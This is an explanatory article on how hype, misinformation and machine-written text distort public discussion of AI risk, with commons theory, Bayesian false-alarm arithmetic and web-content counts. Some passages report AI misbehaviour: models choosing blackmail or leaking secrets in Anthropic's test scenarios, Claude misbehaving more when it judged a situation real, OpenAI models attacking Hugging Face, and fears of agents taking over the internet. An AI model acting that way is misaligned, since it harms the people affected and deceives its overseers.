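# Low-quality content, hype and misinformation about AI risk: how they affect public understanding, trust and policy

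## What counts as degraded discussion of AI risk

AI risk means possible harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes harm that already occurs, such as biased decisions and fraud, and harm that some researchers expect from far more capable systems, up to loss of human control and human extinction. Most people can observe little of this themselves, so they learn about it from news stories, social media, research papers, company statements and arguments with one another. These shared reports and arguments form an information commons, which *Filter Babel* (2026), a paper on AI-made media, describes as a space where people can check claims against common evidence. The word "commons" comes from the study of shared resources such as fisheries. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) adopts the scholars Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom's idea that shared information is such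 a resource: many people produce it, nobody can easily shut others out, and overuse or neglect can degrade it.

Complaints that public discussion of AI risk is failing grew loud in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The post passed 100 million views within days, Fortune (2026) reported. On 14 September President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", in posts collected in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described confusion and fear "exploding across politics, AI labs and business". By November Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, had argued in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* that the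 debate had begun to attract such theories from both sides. Some people believe that companies build AI to make citizens dependent on a basic income from the state. Trump treated calls for limits on AI as a hidden effort to help China.

Researchers also count damage to public information among the harms AI causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a category for pollution of the information ecosystem, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI-made content slowly weakening society's ability to tell fact from fiction. Degraded discussion of AI risk is a narrower problem, limited to one subject, and people write much of it. The two problems overlap when a language model writes text that people use to learn about AI risk.

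### Four kinds of material

Misinformation is a claim that was false or misleading on the evidence available when someone made it, whatever that person intended. In the debate about AI risk, people use the word much more loosely, for at least four kinds of material that call for different responses.

A false report describes an event that did not happen. Daily AI Bites' *Claude Was Blackmailing Engineers to Avoid Being Shut Down* (2026) is an example. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had not blackmailed any real engineers. Anthropic had put models into invented workplace scenarios, where some of them chose blackmail or leaked secrets, and it stated in its account of the research that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. That statement reflected the evidence in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a real cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Because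 a false story about one year can look much like a true story about the next, a checker has to establish what happened, where and when.

An overstated reading starts from a real finding and concludes more than the finding supports. The blackmail tests are an example here too. Fortune (2025) objected to "fear-mongering headlines about an evil AI" that would have people wondering, with every prompt, whether a chatbot was plotting against them. The tests show that a model can choose blackmail under pressures that researchers arranged, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Dismissals of such tests can also be overstated. Internet Governance Project (2026) holds that evidence of autonomy disappears once one examines how the experiments work and what instructions the models received. That is a fair reason to doubt that the models had purposes of their own, but it doesn't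 justify discarding the results. When Anthropic told Claude to judge whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it stated that the situation was real. A model's statements are weak evidence of what drives it, but this result counts against the explanation that Claude was playing along with an obvious exercise.

Much hype belongs with the overstated readings. Hype is a claim that overstates what an AI system can do, did or will soon do, and people use it to warn as well as to sell. It can mislead without including a false sentence. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin the word "glosslighting" for the use of terms that have a modest technical meaning and a grander everyday one, which lets a speaker benefit from the grander meaning but fall back on the modest one when challenged. One of their examples is the paper that introduced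 "chain-of-thought" prompting, a method that makes a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning", although its text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Under their definition, the effect must be foreseeable, but the speaker need not intend to deceive. Their analysis of wording is philosophical, and whether readers actually take away the grander meaning is an empirical question.

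A disputed judgement is a forecast or estimate on which informed people differ. It does not become misinformation because someone rejects it, even for good reasons. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10%. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) attacked the figure as having no evidence behind it.

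Low-quality content takes up a reader's time and gives little or no reliable information, whether or not any of it is false. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a commentary that likens the many AI-generated survey articles now appearing on preprint sites to a "DDoS attack", which disables a website by flooding it with requests. A survey of AI safety research could summarise forty known papers correctly and still be of no use to anyone. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) uses the popular term "AI slop" for the worst such material and points out that sheer volume can make good material harder to find, even without errors. Machine-written text, meaning text that a language model produced wholly or mostly, is a different category, because a careful researcher may use a model to draft a sound report, and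 people wrote empty posts for decades without one.

One statement can belong to several kinds at once. Trump's "HOAX" claim combines a disputed judgement, that AI will not destroy humanity, with an allegation that the people who warn of that danger are deceiving the public. The allegation needs evidence, and Dow points out that Trump offered none.

### Why nobody can mark an extinction estimate true or false

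Fact-checkers can test some claims about AI's future. Trump said that the AI industry needs more energy than the whole United States now produces, perhaps almost double. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False after comparing it with federal and independent studies, which project that data centres will account for 9% to 25% of US electricity demand at various dates between 2028 and 2050. The projections differ, but all are so far below Trump's claim that the rating does not depend on which is right.

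Estimates of the probability of human extinction cannot be checked the way weather forecasts can. A weather service can take all the days on which it gave a 10% chance of rain and count how many were wet, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Waiting for the outcome also helps little. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives the decade. They gave survival probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by 1.1 to 1. That would move an undecided observer from even odds to about 52 to 48. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but nobody would be left to observe it. A warning may also change what people do, so survival could mean either that the danger never existed or that someone acted in time.

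Critics are frustrated, with some reason, that the case for AI risk is hard to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument or single text that an opponent could answer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned of losing control of AI, told Obsolete for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence". His position is consistent, but it does mean that no missed date can refute it. Anyone who is sure of safety faces the same difficulty. After the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever humans can) had been "effectively proven wrong". Krishnan was responding to a real event but overstated what it showed,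 because the reception of one product could not prove that AGI is not imminent.

People can still examine an estimate by asking whether the forecaster said it, what it rests on, and whether it comes with nearer-term predictions that can be tested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which at least gives a time frame to check. People can also examine the reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of people who differ over AI risk into chains of reasoning. Three speakers argued that a safety failure would allow no second chance, a premise that can be debated on its merits. Another attributed fear of extinction to male status anxiety, which, even if true, would not change the size of the danger. Jones is right to complain that journalists repeat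 round numbers and seldom ask where they come from. A newspaper that prints a personal guess as though it were a measurement overstates it, whether or not the guess is reasonable.

### Three rival complaints

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a founding text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to accelerate; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people now. With only one text per camp, the comparison is rough. But people close to each of these outlooks give a different account of what is wrong with the discussion and who it harms.

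Safety advocates worry that false alarms will make sound warnings less credible. Most people cannot check a technical claim about AI, so they judge a new warning partly by how the last one turned out. After a false alarm, they may dismiss a better-founded warning. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, was writing about misinformation on superintelligence in 2018. People outside the movement share the worry about false alarms. In a hostile piece, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus foresees a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". Advocates reply that many of their supposed false alarms were never predictions. Someone who proposes rules for models above a certain size has not forecast that the next such model will cause a disaster, just as someone who writes a building code has not forecast a fire. Audiences may not make this distinction.

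Critics of the industry say that extinction talk hides present harms. Their complaint is mostly about framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, and it could hold even if every extinction warning were sincere. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead point to a future catastrophe that makes discrimination and deepfakes look small. In remarks to the BBC quoted by the Tech Policy Lab, the linguist Emily Bender sees the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". AI Now Institute goes further and argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Kayser-Bril's evidence is largely a sequence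 of events: an open letter in March 2023, the president of the European Commission repeating the extinction framing that September, and a push to weaken the EU's AI Act some months later. This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy but also with several other explanations, and Kayser-Bril doubts that executives ever secretly agreed on a plan.

Opponents of regulation say that panic produces bad law. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a June 2023 TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a flood of doomsday headlines, followed shortly by stringent AI bills. Writers in this camp call the pattern a technopanic and worry that it will prevent growth and let China take the technological lead. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump in September 2026 that there was too much alarmism about AI. Here too, the timing alone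 doesn't show that the headlines led to the bills. A law is also an overreaction only if the danger is smaller than its drafters thought, and calling the response a "panic" assumes an answer to that disputed question.

Two of the complaints start from the same odd fact, that industry leaders are asking governments to restrain their own industry. Kayser-Bril sees this as a clever strategy. Trump saw it as bad business sense, and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Similarly, one camp sees Hubinger's 10% figure as a sober warning, another as a diversion and the third as scaremongering. Any usable test of quality therefore has to examine the statement and its evidence rather than the speaker's side.

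### From supply to policy

Each complaint implies a causal chain that the people making it seldom spell out. In this chain, someone supplies poor material, people see it, and it changes what they believe. Their trust in the people and institutions that speak about AI then shifts, and so does policy attention, which is the share of their speech, hearings, bills and time that lawmakers and officials give to a subject. No single kind of study covers the whole chain.

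| Step | Studies that can test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Text counts, content analyses, case reports, funding records | Whether anyone read the material |
| Exposure | View counts, browsing records, surveys of what people recall seeing | Whether it changed any minds |
| Belief | Experiments that show a message to some people, at random, and not to others | Whether the effect lasts outside the experiment |
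| Trust | Experiments with false alarms and corrections; surveys that return to the same people | In surveys, whether poor material or real events caused the change |
| Policy attention | Counts of speeches, hearings and bills; studies of lawmakers themselves | Whether public opinion, lobbying or events moved them |

The gap between how much content is published and how much of it people see is wider than most critics assume. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a warning much like Coxon's, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Coxon's drew more than 100 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a similar spread at ControlAI, which campaigns about extinction risk. All the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid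 collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. A count of posts or videos would give each of these the same weight. If it relied on a detector, which is software that estimates whether a text is machine-written, it would also include the detector's errors.

A change in belief is easier to measure than to judge. Someone who becomes more afraid after reading a distorted story may end up closer to the truth or further from it, and an experiment can't show which when informed people disagree about what is true. It is easier to judge beliefs about specific facts, such as whether a real engineer received a blackmail threat. Changes in trust are also hard to judge. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* offers its own analogy, in which trust is a stock that poor material can deplete, like fish in a sea. But it is reasonable to lose trust in a source that exaggerated. Safety advocates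 fear that this distrust will spread to sources that did not exaggerate.

Policymakers can act on AI risk before the public pays attention to it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and an official persuaded by such work may act while most voters have never heard the argument. The public's response therefore may not show whether talk of extinction distracts policymakers from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about current harms, but notes that funding and regulatory attention could still shift. Events can also influence officials directly. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to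 slow AI development, and a rise in hearings after such an attack may have nothing to do with the quality of the discussion.

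## Theory: why a shared discussion can fill with poor material

A commons is a resource that a group of people share and that their separate choices can damage. *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), gives the best-known example, a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from the extra grazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's subject was overpopulation, but a short passage on pollution comes closer to the problem of poor information. It describes the damage people do by putting things into a commons, such as sewage into water, fumes into air and "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs into the line of sight". Polluters carry on because their own share of the damage is smaller than the cost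 of treating their waste before releasing it.

The same arithmetic applies to a careless post about AI. If 10,000 people each lose a minute to it, they lose about 167 hours in total. The writer might have prevented that by spending an hour checking the post, but almost all the time saved would have been other people's, so even an honest writer may skip the check.

### What readers use up

Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. It is hard to keep people out of fisheries and groundwater, and use depletes them, so Ostrom calls them common-pool resources. It is also hard to keep people from using knowledge, but their use leaves as much for everyone else, which makes knowledge a public good, like a weather forecast. A debate about AI risk is therefore not depleted by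 having many readers. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Hess and Ostrom add that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy between knowledge and older commons but insists that the difference is fundamental.

A shared discussion can suffer when too many writers compete for the same readers, because time spent on an empty article can't be spent on a better one. Attention belongs to individuals, but on an open platform it is hard to stop strangers from competing for it, so writers draw on it as fishers draw on a shared sea. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) builds on this idea with an economic model in which people who publish AI-made content consider their own profit but ignore the search costs they add for everyone else on the platform. These costs rise with the volume of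 content, but each addition raises them by less than the one before. The paper concludes that welfare could fall even if the law settled every copyright dispute.

Field research has found many shared resources that their users managed successfully for a long time, which is evidence against Hardin's view that ruin was inevitable without private ownership or government control. Most of these resources had clear boundaries, rules that the users could help to change, monitoring, and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders. Hess and Ostrom point out that Hardin described a pasture with no rules rather than a managed commons, and assumed that herdsmen hardly talk and care only about their immediate gain. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous people did take too much from a common pool, but letting them talk to each other was enough to reduce the overuse.

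Hess and Ostrom leave open whether these findings, which come from small and homogeneous groups, apply to something as large as public knowledge. Their caution is relevant to AI risk because an online forum about AI safety can decide who may post and can moderate machine-written text, but the wider public debate has no boundary and nobody has the authority to set one.

### Good items in a growing pile

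Suppose a reader has time for 20 items a day about AI risk and picks them at random from 100 good ones and 100 poor ones. On average, 10 of the 20 will be good. If the number of poor items grows to 900, the reader will see only 2 good ones on average, even though all 100 are still available.

Suppose the reader now has a filter that passes 90% of good items and 10% of poor ones. It lets through 90 of each from the larger pool, so half of what the reader sees is good again.

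| Pool | Good items among 20, no filter | Good items among 20, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good, 100 poor | 10 | 18 |
| 100 good, 900 poor | 2 | 10 |
| 100 good, 8,100 poor | 0.2 | 2 |

The filter is nine times as likely to pass a good item as a poor one, so it can offset at most a ninefold growth in poor material. A reader who had the filter all along still goes from 18 good items a day to 10. The filter also rejects 10 good items, most of them by newcomers if it relies on the writer's reputation.

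Filters work less well when poor material resembles good material. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* warns that machine-made content often looks convincing even when it contains factual errors and bad sourcing. If better polish lets 30% of poor items through the filter instead of 10%, the reader facing 900 poor items gets 5 good items a day instead of 10.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

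Poor material can also make people less willing to believe the good material they find. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate the size of this effect.

Take 1,000 occasions on which someone might warn of a specific danger from an AI system, and suppose that the danger is real on 100 of them. The prior probability, before anyone says anything, is 0.1. Forecasters with a hit rate of 0.8 give a warning on 80 of those 100 occasions. If their false-alarm rate is 0.1, they also give a warning on 90 of the 900 occasions when there is no danger. So 80 of their 170 warnings are right, or 47%. Writing *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

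P(danger given a warning) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + *f* × 0.9)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the forecasters give 360 false warnings, and only 80 of their 440 warnings (18%) are right. They catch as many real dangers as before, but each warning a listener hears is less than half as likely to be right.

Reassurance becomes less informative in the same way when forecasters give it habitually. If forecasters catch 80% of real dangers and raise false alarms in 10% of safe cases, their all-clear lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. If they dismiss most real dangers and catch only 20%, their all-clear lowers it only to 9%, so listeners learn almost nothing from it.

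One careless speaker can make everyone else less credible if listeners do not tell speakers apart. Suppose ten people comment on all 1,000 occasions. Nine of them have the hit rate of 0.8 and the false-alarm rate of 0.1, so 47% of their warnings are right. The tenth gives a warning every time, which lowers the share for the whole group to 32%. Listeners who judge the group as a whole will then trust the nine careful speakers less than their own record deserves, while the tenth gets the attention that 1,000 warnings attract. Credibility here is a shared resource that one person can overuse, like the pasture in Hardin's example. Critics can also act like the tenth speaker when they accept a company's boasts about its product in order to condemn it, a habit known as criti-hype.

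Listeners who keep a separate record for each speaker avoid the problem. They will believe the careful ones 47% of the time and learn to ignore the tenth. A headline about what "AI experts" fear makes separate records harder to keep. But distrust may not spread very far. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, argues that most Americans hold scientists in high regard, and that fights over climate change and a few other subjects come from features of those subjects rather than from general distrust of science. Experiments with false alarms are needed to find out whether listeners actually discount warnings in the way Bayes' theorem implies they should.

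A warning that is right 18% of the time may still deserve action if the danger is serious and precautions take little effort. A speaker who reduces false alarms by staying quiet may also fail to warn of real dangers. The calculation also needs a record of hits and misses, which doesn't exist for estimates of the chance of extinction from AI.

### Why refuting a claim costs more than making it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman just before he watched Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on an Italian talk show. The claim, known as Brandolini's law, was a quip rather than a measurement, but Williamson (2016), in *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*,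 expected most researchers who had argued with pseudoscientists online to recognise it.

Misleading claims are often easier to make than to correct. Claiming that Claude blackmailed an engineer takes one sentence and no evidence. Anyone who wants to correct the claim has to find the original research, establish that the engineer and the workplace were invented, check whether anything similar has happened since, and then explain all this to people who saw only the headline. The person who does this work gets little of the benefit. A good correction helps everyone, including people who did nothing to produce it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to somebody else.

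*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of generating misinformation with the cost of checking it. Seven language models wrote false or misleading articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web then checked them. The average article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. Almost all of that variation came from the cost of writing, because checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. The ratio can therefore grow as writing gets cheaper, even if checking gets no harder. None of the subject areas was AI. The fact-checker could use only public information, and a claim about what happened inside an AI company may well cost more to check.

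Still, 18 cents is a small sum, one published correction can serve any number of readers, and articles that nobody reads don't need correcting. A cheaply produced falsehood also has no guaranteed advantage once a correction reaches the same person. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models prompted to mislead increased people's belief in conspiracy theories. But participants who saw a correction straight afterwards typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Outside a laboratory, corrections tend to arrive late and reach different people, so the cost of delivering them may matter more than the cost of writing them.

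### When a position becomes a badge

Accurate statements can damage a discussion too. In *Why we are poles apart on climate change*, Dan Kahan (2012) blames Americans' disagreement about the climate on a "polluted science-communication environment", not on bad reasoning. People learn most of what they know about science from people they trust who share their values. This usually works well, and groups with very different outlooks come to agree, for example, that mobile-phone radiation is harmless. It fails when a view on a factual question becomes a sign of which group a person belongs to. The Cultural Cognition Project (2013) calls such views "badges of membership".

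Kahan gives the example of a barber in a rural South Carolina town. The barber's opinion has no effect on the climate, but asking customers to sign a petition for action on climate change could get the barber fired, so the sensible choice is to agree with the customers. When everybody makes the same choice, a democracy becomes less likely to adopt policies that fit the evidence. Individually reasonable decisions add up to collective harm, as they do on Hardin's pasture. Teaching people more science does not fix this. The most scientifically literate members of the public were also the most divided, because they were better at working out what their group's position required.

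The danger itself does not determine whether a risk divides people. *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) compares two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer. Americans fought over requiring the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls but calmly accepted a requirement for the hepatitis B vaccine. To test what makes the difference, the researchers used Zika, a new virus that had not yet divided anyone. They showed some members of a large US sample material linking Zika to global warming, and others material linking it to illegal immigration. The global-warming version split people's feelings about the virus along cultural lines, and the immigration version split them in the opposite direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika* adds that one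 group became less worried after the immigration story than after a plain public-health story.

AI risk has begun to attract labels of this kind. Trump linked calls for limits on AI to helping China, and some critics link extinction warnings to the interests of technology companies. People could then take a side on AI safety mainly to show what they think of Trump or Silicon Valley. Kahan (2013) distinguishes "conflict entrepreneurs", who profit from keeping a subject divided, from careless communicators, who feed the division unintentionally. A researcher who adds a jibe at one political party to an otherwise accurate warning would be a careless communicator, and fact-checking would not catch the problem. This does not make polarisation over AI inevitable. Kahan and colleagues stress that most risks never divide the public, and their American examples include medical X-rays and high-voltage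 power lines.

### Filters, chosen sources and open debate

The attention example treats readers as passive, but people become choosier when the quality of what they see gets worse. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, work out when this is enough. In their model, writers choose whether to put effort into an item and earn the same amount per view either way. Readers choose whether to pay a cost to seek out good items. Selective reading can survive only if

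*mσ*(1 − *σ*)(*b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>L</sub>) > *c*<sub>A</sub>

where *m* is the number of items, *σ* the share that a reader has time for, *b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>L</sub> the extra value of a good item over a poor one, and *c*<sub>A</sub> the cost of being selective. With 20 items and time for half of them, selectivity can replace at most 5 poor items with good ones. If each replacement is worth 1 and the search costs 10, nobody bothers, writers stop making an effort, and quality collapses. If each replacement is worth 3 and the search costs 2, good and poor material can coexist.

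In one such simulated case, the model's equations predict that 93% of writers will be in the high-effort group even though only about 4% of readers are selective. A few selective readers can support good work for everybody because they read only the writers who produce it. This answers Hardin's pessimism, but it assumes that readers who make the effort to judge quality always recognise it, which fits AI risk poorly. Someone who spends an evening comparing two technical arguments about whether an AI system would deceive its makers may still not know which is better.

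Institutions also adapt. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) describes floods of low-quality AI-made submissions to shared projects, including open-source software. The preprint site arXiv, where much AI research first appears, changed its policy on review articles in computer science and limited how often people can submit papers of any kind. These are the kind of rules Ostrom found in lasting commons, but they take up some of honest contributors' time.

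Most readers also return to a few sources rather than picking items at random, so a person who reads the same newspaper every day may never notice a thousand new posts. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews behavioural research and identifies three common misperceptions, including that average exposure to problematic content is high and that algorithms are largely to blame for it. The review covers misinformation in general and predates the recent growth in machine-written text, but it is another reason not to treat the number of poor items as a measure of exposure. Relying on a few sources protects people best when they already have good ones. Many people who first encountered AI risk through Coxon's post had no good sources on the subject, and choosing sources that share one's values fails when positions become signs of group membership.

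A crowded debate may also be more open, because tools that make writing easier help people who lack time, training or fluent English. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* acknowledges that AI is producing useful and even groundbreaking contributions alongside the spam. Suppose that 80 of the 800 items added to the original pool are good. A reader with the 90/10 filter now meets about 13 good items a day, down from 18 with the smaller pool, and a reader without any filter meets fewer than 4. But the pool also gains 80 good items, and one that settles a question can make up for many wasted minutes because everyone can reuse it.

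The case for openness therefore depends on good filters, and somebody has to decide what they remove. For disputed judgements such as Hubinger's 10% estimate, that decision can settle the dispute before people have debated it.

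## Counts of machine-written text on the web and in AI safety forums

Researchers estimate how much of the web is machine-written by running a sample of pages through a detector. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) did this for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2021 to July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages in that snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

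Other counts give very different figures. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from the same archive. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a different archive and estimated that by mid-2025 about 35% of newly published websites had AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

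Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, has a browser extension that scans social media posts as users scroll past them. In the spring and summer of 2026, users who agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the detector classed 13.8% of all the posts and about 26% of posts longer than 250 words as AI-generated.

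Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and most recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl and, after correcting for detector errors, estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Count | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
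| Pew Research Center | The dated pages among them, published since ChatGPT | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites in English, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles and listicles in English, early 2026 | 50% |
| Pangram | Posts of 50 words or more that its users scrolled past, 2026 | 13.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text to test, August 2026 | 24% |

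### Why the counts differ

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the age of the pages. An archive of the whole web includes many pages written before chatbots existed, so its overall share of machine-written text will be lower than the share among new pages. The kind of page also matters, because companies publish articles and listicles to attract visitors from search engines, and a model can write these far more cheaply than a person can. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew Research Center samples carried a publication date, so its 35% figure describes dated pages, not everything published since 2022.

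The studies also count different things. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted. The Pew Research Center counts any page that scores at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), which includes some pages that a person wrote and a model then edited.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took the plateau in Graphite's figures as a sign that machine-generated writing may have a limit, at least for now. But the machine-written share of the whole web can keep rising after the share among new articles levels off. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pages written by people and gains 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written. After one year 8% of the archive is machine-written, and after three years 19%. The rise in this example slows each year, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the rise on the web sped up, from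 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. Something besides new articles must be contributing, perhaps the web pages of shops, clubs and small firms, which Graphite left out.

For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, about three times the Pew Research Center's figure for the month before, which came from the same archive and used one of the same detectors. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive. If the same share of English pages was excluded, and none of those pages contained any AI text, including them would lower the estimate only to 19%. The rest of the gap is probably due to how each team prepared the text. The Pew Research Center gave the detector all the body text of a page, which can include menus and notices, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text and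 later adjusted for pages the detector had missed.

### Who sees the text

Machine-written pages are most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. About 12% of pages contained AI text in the top tier, a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier of small businesses, local groups and personal sites. Pages on .com addresses were about five times as likely to contain AI text as pages on .gov or .edu addresses. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT results, although it didn't measure how many people read them.

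Pangram's count seems to support the opposite conclusion. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* argues that the count settles the matter because the extension scans only posts that users see. Pangram classified more than 40% of the long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated and 98% of Reddit replies as human-written. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on where these users spend their time, and about a third of the posts came from LinkedIn. Pangram also counted each post once, however many people saw it.

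Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a "lower bound" because people who install a detector are likely to block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but these users may also spend more time than average on professional networks, which would raise the figures. Finding out which effect is larger would require a sample of ordinary users.

Spero has a commercial reason to find a lot of machine-written text, because Pangram sells tools to detect it. CJR (2026), a journalism review, describes Pangram's partnership with Substack to let readers scan posts, and 404 Media disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with it. Spero's count could still be right, but Pangram also supplied detectors for the other four studies, so their agreement about the trend is less independent than it looks. This is less of a concern for two of them, because Graphite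 found a similar trend with detectors from two other companies, and Visokay and colleagues checked English pages with an unrelated open-source detector.

### How often detectors are wrong

The open detector that the Pew Research Center used flagged about 1% of pages in the 2021 and 2022 snapshots as machine-written. Hardly any pages from before ChatGPT can be machine-written, so nearly all of these flags are mistakes. This suggests that the detector wrongly flags about 1% of human-written pages.

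Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of them correctly flags 90 posts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human-written posts, it adds 9 more, for a total of 99. That is close to the true count of 100 because the 9 wrong flags nearly offset the 10 machine-written posts it missed. The total is accurate, but 9 writers are falsely accused, and the results don't show which ones.

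The proportion of wrong flags depends on how common machine-written posts are:

| Machine-written posts in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 315 | 6.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |

On a site where almost everyone writes their own posts, more than half the flags would be false and the count would be nearly double the true number. Low figures therefore call for caution. Bestvater and colleagues report that about 1% of .gov and .edu pages showed signs of AI writing in 2026. The most recent .gov figure rests on about five flagged pages out of 669, and all of them could be false flags.

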